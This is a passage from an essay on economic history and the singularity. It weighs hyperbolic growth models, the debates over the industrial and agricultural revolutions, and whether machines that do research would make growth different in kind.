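Kremer also tested his theory without fitting a curve, by comparing regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with the most land and people should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. As the theory predicts, the Old World had the densest population in 1500, followed by the Americas, with Australia far behind. But there are only a handful of such regions, and they differed in more than size, including in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

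In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned the curve into a statistical model of world product. He added random shocks at every moment, so that an early plague or lucky invention can delay or hasten everything after it. Fitting the model to data since 10,000 BC, he estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. If one doubling took 100 years, the next three would take about 68, 47 and 32 years, and the infinite series of doublings would take about 315 years in total.

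When Roodman ran his model forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. Changing which data he included moved the date to between 2041 and 2060. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite was only about 1 in 10^69. The model's simulated histories also resemble the real one, with actual world product mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When Roodman plotted world product with both axes on logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared as small deviations from a straight line.

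He took his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. The laws of physics rule out infinite output, since sunlight and the Earth's internal heat limit what an economy on Earth can produce. When he let production use up natural resources in a related model, output surged and then fell to zero.

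A simpler reason for doubt is that world product took 19 years to double before 2019. It would have taken 13 years on a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047.

### How the hyperbola ended

Population has departed more clearly from its earlier accelerating trend. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve implied that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The precise date was a joke, but the curve fitted the past well. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In 2026 there are a little over eight billion people.

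The cause was the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones that has followed rising incomes almost everywhere. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, and that link broke once richer parents chose to have fewer children. When Roodman fitted his model to population alone, the median date of the explosion moved later, to 2175, with a standard error of nearly half a century.

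World product growth has slowed less than population growth, but it has not kept accelerating either. Income per head in the United States has grown at about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Roodman argues that such steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. If output feeds back into every input, including knowledge, standard growth models almost never settle at a constant positive rate, and economists usually get one by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. He concedes that the past two centuries remain a puzzle for his view. Anyone who expects acceleration to resume needs something to replace the link between output and population growth, which no longer holds. One candidate is machines that can do research, because output could then buy more researchers directly, as models of automated research assume.

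### Whether the data can decide

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, found that the early figures were much weaker than the growth curves suggest. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data that economists had not used, and the most reliable of it was slightly hard to reconcile with hyperbolic growth. He accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend and thought that a single transition fitted the evidence at least as well.

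Whether population growth sped up long before industry depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. With 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and about 430 million in 1500, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and about every 1,120 years after it, so growth seems to have sped up. If there were really 255 million people in AD 1, half as many again, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 1,990 years, and growth would have slowed. The estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by that much. One database that climate modellers use gives an uncertainty of 75 per cent either way.

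Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this in the comments on Garfinkel's essay but drew a different conclusion. He argued that if the ancient data are worthless, they aren't evidence against either reading, and the choice has to rest on the period since 1500. Growth rose repeatedly in that period, and a few constant rates describe that pattern badly. A series of separate modes also needs more adjustable numbers than one curve, so it should fit better even if it is false. He suspected that people take sudden jumps seriously mainly because they have heard of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Christiano's point is fair for 1500 to 1900, but he acknowledged that the slower growth of recent decades is a problem for a continuous curve.

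AI Impacts, a research group, plotted the logarithm of world product against the logarithm of its doubling time, a chart on which hyperbolic growth makes a straight line. Industrialisation came out almost perfectly on trend. But AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) calls this analysis "very crude" and disclaims any considered view. Roodman's test is more demanding. He fitted his model only to the data up to 1700 and used it to simulate output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile when he repeated the test, even though the model by then included early industrial growth. All four of his data points since 1990 were unusually low.

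Even the most carefully built single curve shows a break in the nineteenth century and a slowdown in the late twentieth. Economic historians have lowered their estimates of British growth in the early decades of industry, which makes the break more gradual, but hardly anyone now disputes that growth changed. The evidence for steady acceleration before 1500 is much weaker. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy still calls the past a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The data seem to better support Garfinkel's view that nobody really knows how fast the population grew before 1500.

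A process that never changes can still produce a sudden break in growth, as Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) show in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*. They treat invention as tinkering, in which people modify one good or combine up to four, and every combination has the same small chance of yielding something useful. Fifty kinds of goods can make 230,300 different groups of four, while a hundred kinds can make 3,921,225, about seventeen times as many. Variety therefore barely grows for a long time and then rises very quickly. The model produces something like the Industrial Revolution without any special cause in eighteenth-century England. However, its parameters were chosen to match growth since AD 1, so the good match does not independently confirm the model.

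The modern data may not fit either reading. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity (the part of output that labour and capital do not account for) rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after fifty years, whereas 2 per cent growth would take it to 269. The percentage rate therefore falls as productivity rises, instead of increasing as it does in hyperbolic growth. For the distant past, his model suggests constant yearly gains whose size occasionally changed. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same conclusion about modern growth even when they started from a prior that gave it low probability, and found that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern. This work supports the idea of breaks but gives no reason to think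 that a new one is due.

### A repeated pattern or a continued curve

Hanson sees a singularity as the next in a series, and he wrote in 2008 that the Industrial Revolution also deserved to be called one. The published article opens with a prediction of a discontinuity "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but Hanson later explained that his last draft had said "just as dramatic". By the growth test, a singularity of this kind would be a third revolution of the same type as farming and industry.

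On Roodman's reading, a singularity would continue a growth curve that foragers were already on. Growth would become enormous but would still follow the same equation it always had. This gives even less reason to call a singularity new in kind.

Sudden breaks and steady acceleration can both lead to a singularity. Suppose that every growth mode lasts for nine doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before. If the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, its mode lasts 57 years, the next about 20 weeks, and the one after that about a day. Roodman points out that a chain of such revolutions would produce a singularity in steps instead of a smooth curve. Hanson wrote that it was unclear how many faster modes could follow the next one before growth reached physical limits, but he thought it very likely to reach them within a few decades.

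Speed could still matter in a way that growth figures do not show. When output doubled every nine centuries, nobody lived to see a doubling, whereas someone born in 1950 has seen several. Industrialisation changed how growth relates to a human life, and a doubling time of weeks would change it again by leaving people too little time to correct their mistakes. But the forecast that this will happen rests on two earlier jumps or on a curve that recent growth no longer follows. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900, and argues that because we don't know why it rose before then, there is some chance it will rise sharply again. That is a reason to keep the possibility open, but output figures would not show whether people or machines were doing the inventing.

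### Lists of turning points

Some advocates look at the timing of events instead of output. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil included a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from hundreds of millions of years to about a decade.

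Others have drawn up similar lists and reached different conclusions. In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis condensed thirteen lists of milestones into one list of 28. He fitted both an exponential and an S-shaped curve to it, and on the S-shaped curve the rate of change peaked in about 1990. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, fitted one hyperbola to the series that Kurzweil and Modis had used and another to a series by the physicist Alexander Panov. The first reached infinity in 2029 and the second in 2027. He took these dates as the point at which acceleration would give way to a slowdown. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2006 that the intervals between the most important events in human history halve each time, so that the events converge on about 2040, but he warned that the pattern might be an illusion of memory.

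How memory could create it is easy to see with an invented history. Suppose that exactly one important event has happened every century for the past 102,400 years, which makes 1,024 events and no acceleration at all. A complete list would give a flat line on Kurzweil's chart, because the next event always comes 100 years later. Historians, however, know more about recent centuries and are choosier about remote ones. Suppose that they remember one event from 100 years ago, one from 200, one from 400, and so on, doubling the distance each time. They end up with eleven events, and these are the most recent six:

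| Remembered event (years ago) | Years until the next remembered event | Events that actually happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 8 |
| 800 | 400 | 4 |
| 400 | 200 | 2 |
| 200 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | None yet | None |

If a historian picks events so that each is half as long ago as the one before, the events form a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Each event seems to arrive twice as fast as the last, and the series converges on the present. A historian who picked events the same way in the year 1000 would have found that history converged on the year 1000. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection to Kurzweil's chart in 2006, arguing that a chart built this way always puts the singularity close to the date it is drawn.

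The chart's layout makes the illusion stronger. The chart lists only past events, so the gap between one event and the next can never be longer than the time since the first. Half of the chart is therefore empty whatever the history. The scale also hides disagreement, because an error of a factor of two takes up less than 4 per cent of an axis running from ten years to four billion. Charts of economic growth that use a logarithmic scale for time share part of this problem, since they must count back from some date. Hanson used 2050, which he called "somewhat arbitrary", and added a second chart of growth rate against size that needed no date.

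Kurzweil replied to the charge that he had picked events to suit his argument by plotting fifteen lists compiled by others, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had made a calendar of cosmic history. The compilers disagreed about which events mattered and when they happened, but the combined points still followed the same trend, with more scatter. This answers the charge well, but it does not solve the problem of memory. All the compilers lived in the twentieth century or later and relied on much the same evidence, so recent events would look more important to all of them.

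Lists made at widely separated dates would be a better check. If memory alone produced the acceleration, each list should converge on roughly the year its compiler wrote it. Roodman cites an early list by François Meyer, who in 1947 dated upswings in human development to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If that ratio held, the next upswing would come in about 2010 and the series would converge in about 2200, about 250 years after Meyer wrote. This is slight evidence that the acceleration is not purely an illusion of memory, but four dates are very few, and Meyer offered them in support of a law of acceleration he already believed in.

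## How historians have argued over breaks in history

The last upswing on Meyer's list, in 1750, falls in the period that historians have argued about longest. Advocates of a singularity often use Britain's industrialisation as their model of a break in history, and it is far better documented than the arrival of farming. But historians have disputed for a century whether it was a break at all. If it was not, these advocates lose their best precedent for forecasting another.

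### Whether Britain had an industrial revolution

The Oxford economist Arnold Toynbee, uncle of the more famous historian of the same name, made "industrial revolution" a standard English phrase through lectures that his friends published in 1884, the year after he died. He dated the change from about 1760. In his account, factories displaced cottage industry, enclosure drove small farmers off the land, and free competition replaced the old rules on wages and trade, all within a few generations and with terrible suffering for workers. *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* traces how, between about 1890 and 1914, his successors' views on the timing and nature of these changes lined up with the quarrel between free traders and supporters of tariffs.

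John Clapham, an economic historian at Cambridge, surveyed Britain region by region and trade by trade in *An Economic History of Modern Britain* (1926). He concluded that no British industry had completed a technical revolution before 1830, and that old and new ways of working existed side by side almost everywhere. The 1851 census supports his conclusion, with about 1.8 million people in farming and a million in domestic service, but only about half a million in cotton, the leading factory industry.

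After the Second World War, historians turned to estimates of national output. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole (1962) found that output per head began to rise quickly at the end of the eighteenth century, which seemed to fit the economist Walt Rostow's idea of a sudden "take-off" into growth. In the 1980s, C. Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts sharply lowered these estimates of growth. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015) extended the record back to the thirteenth century.

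| Estimate of output per head | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole, 1962 | 1780–1801 | 1.08% | 65 years |
| Deane and Cole, 1962 | 1801–1831 | 1.61% | 43 years |
| Harley, 1982 | 1770–1815 | 0.33% | 210 years |
| Harley, 1982 | 1815–1841 | 0.86% | 81 years |
| Crafts, 1985 | 1780–1801 | 0.35% | 198 years |
| Crafts, 1985 | 1801–1831 | 0.52% | 134 years |
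| Broadberry and colleagues, 2015 | 1270–1700 (England) | 0.20% | 347 years |
| Broadberry and colleagues, 2015 | 1700–1870 (Britain) | 0.48% | 145 years |

Much of the difference comes from how heavily each historian weighted cotton. By Harley's figures, cotton output grew by 2,200 per cent between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 per cent. An earlier index by Walther Hoffmann had assumed that industries without records grew as fast as the average of the others, which doubled the weight of cotton and iron. Suppose, for example, that every industry except cotton grew by half over those 45 years. Total industrial output would have grown by 1.7 per cent a year if cotton began as 3 per cent of it, and by 2.3 per cent a year if cotton began as 6 per cent.

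Rondo Cameron went further in 1982 and called the phrase "industrial revolution" a misnomer for a long, drawn-out process. Most gradualists do not go that far. Crafts and Harley agreed in 1992 that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was historically unique, and denied only that new manufacturing methods made it jump in a single generation. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, still described a gradual acceleration instead of a take-off.

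Steam was a small and late part of the technical change that brought about modern growth. The steam engine raised growth in output per worker by only about 0.01 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1800, and by about 0.4 points a year after 1850, once high-pressure engines had spread to factories and railways. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2004) nevertheless concluded that technical change, including the new machinery that embodied it, accounted for the whole acceleration to modern growth.

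Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson thought this kind of accounting was the wrong tool. In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, a working paper (Berg and Hudson 1990) that became an article in 1992, they argued that national averages hide fast, concentrated change. If one region makes up a tenth of the economy and grows by 5 per cent a year while the rest stands still, national growth is only half a per cent. Thirty years later the region is more than four times as large and makes up about a third of the economy, yet national growth has reached only 1.6 per cent. The lives of people in the region have changed drastically, though the change in the national figures is gradual. The same arithmetic hides Hanson's new growth modes inside old ones.

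Berg and Hudson also doubted the figures. Crafts had assumed that services grew no faster than industry, though finance and transport were changing visibly, and the estimates left out several industries, including glass, pottery and chemicals. Small new firms kept few records. Berg and Hudson argued that these errors all make growth look slower than it was, so they do not cancel out. They also pointed out that when Crafts applied the same statistical method to seven European countries, only Britain and Hungary showed a prolonged rise in the trend of industrial growth. Because the method failed to detect industrialisation in Germany or Russia, it is a poor guide to whether Britain's was revolutionary.

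In 1997 the economist Peter Temin added evidence from trade. If only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have exported those and imported most other manufactures, but it also exported pottery, silverware, soap and stationery. Crafts and Harley replied with a model in which a growing population and limited farmland led Britain to export a wide range of goods even though technical progress was narrow. The gradualists' estimates of average growth have mostly held up since then. Berg and Hudson's better point still holds even if those estimates are right, because a country can reorganise its work, towns and sources of power while its growth rate barely changes.

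### Land, coal and useful knowledge

E. A. Wrigley, a historian of population, shifted the argument from growth rates to limits on growth. In what he called an organic economy, nearly all energy comes from plants that grew recently. Food powers people, fodder powers horses, and wood is burned to heat homes and make bricks and iron. All of these need land, so every use of energy competes with every other. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo took this limit to be permanent. Coal removed it because coal is the stored growth of ancient forests and takes up hardly any farmland. Wrigley calculated that replacing the heat from coal burned in England and Wales would have required woodland covering about 13 per cent of the country's surface in 1750, 35 per cent in 1800 and 150 per cent in 1850. By then, an organic economy could not have reached the same size, however well it was managed.

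Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) measure the same change in *When Did Growth Begin?*, using two of the best-recorded series in English history, wages and population. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If people had learned to produce more between those dates, the same number of workers on the same land would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population rose together, which suggests that productivity had improved.

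Bouscasse and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate English productivity. They found no growth before 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. On these estimates, growth began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, to which some historians credit it, and well before steam. The uncertainty is wide (1 to 4 per cent for the earlier rate and 3 to 8 for the later one), and the method assumes that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark had shown English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that it was 96 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and they traced part of the disagreement to an error in the better-known version of Clark's series.

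Their most useful result for judging breaks is that output came to depend less on land. Before the Industrial Revolution, 1 per cent more land would have raised output by about 0.54 per cent. By 1860 the figure had fallen to 0.29 per cent. On these estimates, doubling the number of workers and the amount of capital on the same land would have raised output by 38 per cent in 1760 and by 64 per cent a century later. When they held the importance of land fixed instead, productivity after 1800 seemed to grow by 16 per cent a decade rather than 5. Output became less dependent on land under either method, but the size of the break depends on how that change is counted. Counting it as productivity growth makes the break look like a leap, while counting it separately leaves only a modest acceleration.

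Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, asks why modern growth did not fade as earlier golden ages had. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, a few centuries of better techniques can raise wages for generations before wages slowly sink back. Mokyr distinguishes knowledge of how things work from knowledge of how to do things, and argues that after about 1700 each began to advance the other. His favourite example, which he gave in Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), is the steam engine. It depended on seventeenth-century discoveries about steam, air pressure and the vacuum. Sadi Carnot, James Joule and Rudolf Clausius then worked out thermodynamics by studying steam engines, and Rudolf Diesel used it to design a better engine.

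Mokyr also credits a change in attitudes. Most societies have revered the learning of their ancestors, but Europeans came to think that Aristotle and their own grandfathers could be wrong. This better explains why the process continued than why it started. Mechanics such as James Hargreaves, who built the spinning jenny, needed little science, and the feedback loop between science and technology formed slowly. More than a century passed between Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 and Carnot's theory of 1824. The loop also depended on human minds at every step, so industrialisation fails the inventor test however large its effects.

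### Whether farming was a revolution

The Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe applied the idea of an industrial revolution to prehistory. In *Man Makes Himself* (1936), he described a "Neolithic revolution" in which people took control of their food supply by planting crops and keeping animals. Villages, stored surpluses, pottery and larger populations followed. He thought the Neolithic and industrial changes both deserved to be called revolutions because population growth sped up with each.

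Archaeologists have since found that the parts of Childe's package arrived at very different times. The political scientist James C. Scott emphasised in *Against the Grain* (2017) that the first small states in Mesopotamia appeared only around 3100 BC, more than four thousand years after people there first settled down and domesticated crops. In between, people fished, hunted, herded and farmed in changing combinations, and often left their fields when disease, drought or tax collectors made farming unattractive.

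The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow went further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). Experiments suggest that deliberate harvesting and sowing could turn wild wheat into a domestic crop in a few decades, or at most two centuries, but in the Middle East the process took about three thousand years. Graeber and Wengrow took the delay as a sign that people were cultivating plants without committing to farming as a way of life. They also pointed to Britain, where people took up cereals, largely gave them up around 3300 BC, and went back to gathering hazelnuts while keeping their cattle and pigs.

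Some of what Childe thought farming made possible appeared long before it. In a 2023 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford University, described graves at Sungir, near Moscow, where foragers buried their dead 32,000 years ago. The dead wore clothes sewn with thousands of beads and lay beside mammoth tusks that must have taken hundreds of hours to straighten. Morris said that if the graves dated from 2000 BC, archaeologists would assume they belonged to a powerful chief and his family.

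Scott, Graeber and Wengrow have refuted the idea that farming was a single event that nobody could resist or reverse, but they have not shown that it changed nothing. A community in Britain could go back to gathering hazelnuts, but the far larger world population that farming came to support could not have lived without it. Farming took thousands of years to become irreversible, and no generation would have noticed the change.

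A change can remove a long-standing limit even if it is gradual in every series that historians measure. Coal had freed Britain from the limits of its woodlands by 1850, but steam hardly affected measured growth for most of the previous century. For a singularity, slow productivity growth would likewise be weak evidence that nothing fundamental is changing. It would be equally weak evidence that something is, because growth is also slow in ordinary periods. Historians could recognise Britain's escape from the limits of its land because they could identify the old limit and show that the economy had exceeded it. Anyone who claims that a comparable break is under way should be able to do the same.

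### Morris's projection

Morris is one of the few professional historians to have taken the idea of a singularity seriously in print. He reached it by accident while working on *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010). To find out when Western societies had pulled ahead of Eastern ones, he devised an index of social development. It scores the most developed region of each half of Eurasia on energy use, the size of its largest city, its capacity for war and its information technology. The highest score on each measure in the year 2000 is set at 250 points.

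The Western score rose by about 900 points between the end of the ice age and 2000. Morris then extended the Western and Eastern scores to see when the East would catch up, and they met in 2103 at about 5,000 points. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he described the projected rise as roughly nine times the change since the ice age. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that it was four times, which fits his own figures better. He found the projected rise mind-boggling and expected it to transform what it means to be human.

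The projection depends on how Morris extends the curve and how he scores the index. The Western score grew more than fivefold in the twentieth century, from about 170 in 1900 to about 906 in 2000, and Morris has it grow more than fivefold again in this century. If it gained the same number of points as in the last century, it would reach only about 1,640. War-making and information technology supplied 500 of the 906 points in 2000 but only about 8 of the 170 in 1900, so nuclear weapons and computers account for two-thirds of the twentieth century's rise. An index that gave more weight to food or length of life would rise much more gently. Morris's index is a reasonable summary of how powerful societies have become, but he did not design it to forecast anything, and he says that the future will probably not follow the line.

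Morris's argument from the past is stronger than the projection. At 3.5 per cent a year, the world economy would grow about thirtyfold in a century. He imagines telling a forager at the end of the ice age that output would grow thirtyfold. She could understand the number, but foraging could not produce that much. Her descendants would have to become farmers, with permanent villages, new diseases, chiefs and kings. He thinks another thirtyfold increase would require an equally thorough change, because the world cannot supply thirty times as much of the resources it uses now. Since the argument is about constraints, it gives reason to expect another revolution on the scale of farming or industry, but not one different in kind from both.

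Morris goes further on machine intelligence. He once entertained the idea that people and machines would merge, but in 2023 he thought it more likely that machines would become a separate kind of intelligence with little interest in merging. He compared people's chances of understanding such machines to a horse's chances of understanding its owner, and people's situation to that of the Neanderthals, who probably could not conceive of the threat from *Homo sapiens*. Like Vinge, he had to look to evolution, rather than the history of technology, for a precedent.

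He considers three futures: humanity goes extinct, it turns into something superhuman, or life goes on much as it is with better gadgets, as in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. He dismisses the third because of climate change and limited resources, and because every major shift in wealth and power has brought mass violence, which nuclear weapons now make far more dangerous. He is hopeful that people will avoid extinction, and concludes that transformation is then the only plausible outcome.

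The choice is less stark than Morris suggests. A future like *The Jetsons* is easy to reject because its technology has advanced without changing its people, which no historian would expect. A more serious middle path would have societies change as much in this century as in the last, while growth slows as the population ages. Morris's own data also show that development can fall for centuries without human extinction, as it did in several dark ages.

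### Why most historians keep away from the future

Morris says his colleagues' reaction has been mixed. The kindest have said that it is nice to see somebody interest the public in history, but that this kind of work is not really serious. He traces the attitude to the nineteenth century, when historians in European universities defined themselves by exhaustive work in government archives and looked down on writers such as Voltaire, Montesquieu and Smith, who had grand schemes of social evolution. He accepts part of the criticism, because historians who advised governments based on their knowledge of the past have a poor record, and archives hold no evidence about things that have not happened. But he thinks historians should find ways to test projections rather than stop making them.

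In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about the future of AI, Fisher and Severini (2025) recount a forecast by the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on how fast the world's coal output was doubling. Five years later he extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, so his forecast can now be tested.

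Adams estimated that coal output doubled every ten years. At that rate, output would have grown from roughly 800 million tonnes in 1900 to more than 4 trillion tonnes in 2025, several times the world's known reserves. The real figure was about 9 billion. Adams's curve had fitted sixty years of data well, but nothing in those data could have shown when growth would slow.

Most of the objections that Fisher and Severini collect come from philosophers, economists and forecasters. Historians have mainly stayed out of the debate. Fisher and Severini argue that academics in the humanities and social sciences have been indifferent to very long-range history and left it to enthusiasts, who developed their own vocabulary and methods without much outside criticism. They think that sceptics who fit curves are no more reliable. In 2005, for example, Modis used an S-shaped curve to estimate that internet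 use would level off at around 72 per cent, but it has passed 90 per cent in the United States.

They also argue that anyone confident that machines as capable as people will arrive soon and transform society must believe that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that technology will keep improving exponentially, and that the historical process has stayed much the same over the long run. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with a difference in kind. Yudkowsky pointed to this difficulty when he objected to extending hardware trends past the arrival of smarter machines. An advocate of a difference in kind can avoid the problem by arguing from the abilities of machines instead of extrapolating past trends.

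### The singularity as a past event

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician and blogger Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity has already happened and that people call it the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century. (An event's past light cone contains everything that could have affected it.) He dated the singularity's end to the close of 1918. He introduced the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", but he supported it with a serious checklist of the features expected of a singularity.

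Shalizi lists several changes. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses could not foresee. Daily life, thought and social organisation changed beyond recognition, old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced the fusion of human beings with machines. The strangest items on the list are the vast, inhuman systems that process information and control people's lives, which Shalizi identifies as the market and modern bureaucracies, public and private. He wrote that they are not intelligent in the way that people are, but they calculate ceaselessly, expand wherever they can, and are indifferent to the people who make them up.

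The economist Brad DeLong took up the argument and divided the period since 1750 into two stages: the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns the world is likely to grow into. If so, most of the transformation that ordinary people experienced came after the arrival of steam power, and a good part of it after Shalizi's closing date. Morris similarly said in 2022 that the human condition had in many ways changed more in the past century than in the previous 100,000 years.

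Shalizi's argument is very effective against definitions of the singularity that rest on speed, disorientation or loss of control. Anyone who says that a singularity is new because change will be bewildering has to explain why 1830 does not count as one. The argument is less effective against the claim about invention. Markets and bureaucracies set prices, move goods and organise research, but the people inside them design the engines. In a 2025 *Science* article, Shalizi, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans applied the comparison to AI itself. They argued that large AI models are less like new minds than like writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, because they too organise and pass on what people already know. If that description continues to hold, AI belongs among the technologies that extended human invention. It would no longer fit systems that regularly discovered things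 nobody knew.

### Historians on AI since 2025

Mokyr was reluctant to predict anything in his interview with Aventine, shortly after the Nobel announcement. Asking him what AI would do, he said, was like asking Newcomen how the steam engine would change the world. He was still optimistic, mostly because AI could let teachers and doctors fit their services to each person, but he did not expect a world of plenty. He worried about climate change, government debt and ageing populations, and would be content if AI kept living standards from falling.

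Mokyr also thinks that AI will not put most people out of work. He asked whether "this time is different" in an article ten years earlier, and his answer is still basically no, because ageing societies are short of workers and new technology keeps creating jobs that nobody had imagined. His grandmother in 1910 would not have understood the words "video game designer". History supports him only if people remain better than machines at some of the new tasks, which advocates of a singularity deny. Mokyr's own theory gives them some support. He says that a loop in which science and technique feed each other need not settle down. The loop's speed has so far depended on how quickly people can learn and experiment.

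Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, is more pessimistic about the institutions around the technology. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), he examines leading economies that lost their inventive edge, including Song China, the Dutch Republic and Victorian Britain. He argues that exploring new ideas requires many independent people trying different things, while exploiting known ideas favours large organisations, and that societies that become good at exploiting known ideas often lose the ability to explore new ones. He therefore warns against relying on AI for a great leap forward. This is a real objection to a singularity, but it applies only if AI remains a tool that people and their organisations use.

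Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, denies that AI is a tool in that sense. In *Nexus* (2024) and in many talks since, he has argued that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. Printing presses and atomic bombs gave people more power, but a press could not write a book, and a bomb could not choose its target or invent a bigger bomb. Of the historians who have written about AI, Harari comes closest to saying that it differs in kind from earlier technologies, and he bases this view on what machines can do rather than on any pattern in the past.

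## Machines that invent

Harari's case rests on what machines can do, and advocates of a singularity can turn it into an argument with four premises. In every earlier revolution, machines took over muscle work or particular skills while people went on inventing. A machine able to do all research would take over the inventing as well. Firms could manufacture such machines the way they manufacture looms or generators. Growth would no longer have to wait for children to grow up and train as scientists. If all of this is true, a singularity would pass the inventor test. It would also remove a limit on every earlier society, which could have no more inventors than its population supplied.

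Good's ultraintelligent machine could do all research by definition. The argument also holds for machines no better than a competent researcher, if they could do every part of the job and cost less than a researcher's salary.

### Tools for inventors

The obvious objection to the first premise is that people have been changing how they invent for centuries, so a sceptic can treat AI as the next such change. Printing let scholars who never met work from the same tables and diagrams. Experiments let them settle disputes without appealing to Aristotle. The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace remarked that logarithms had doubled an astronomer's life by shortening calculations. Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park in 1876 and employed a team to invent to order. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead later called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the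 nineteenth century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using more than a thousand hours of computer time to check cases that nobody could have checked by hand.

These tools helped inventors do more, but none of them was an inventor. Appel and Haken chose the strategy for their proof and wrote the program. The nearest predecessor of a manufactured inventor is probably the industrial laboratory, together with the universities that staffed it, because they greatly increased the number of researchers. But a researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and a country can put only so many of its people into laboratories, whereas anyone with the chips to run a program can copy it in minutes.

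This reply holds only if machines do all of the inventing. Until then, the sceptic can fairly say that AI is an unusually good tool for human inventors.

### When growth accelerates

In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. That loop broke when people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Machine researchers would restore it, because extra output could be spent on more of them, which would raise output further. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how much harder each advance is than the one before.

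Suppose that an economy has ten researchers and that doubling its technology takes 200 researcher-years, so the first doubling takes 20 years. Output doubles along with technology. If the researchers are people whose numbers don't respond to output, there are still ten for the next doubling. If they are machines, and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on buying and running them, there are 20 for the next doubling and 40 for the one after.

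| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Years per doubling with ten human researchers | Years per doubling when output buys researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 10, 5 |
| Twice as much | 20, 40, 80 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Three times as much | 20, 60, 180 | 20, 30, 45 |

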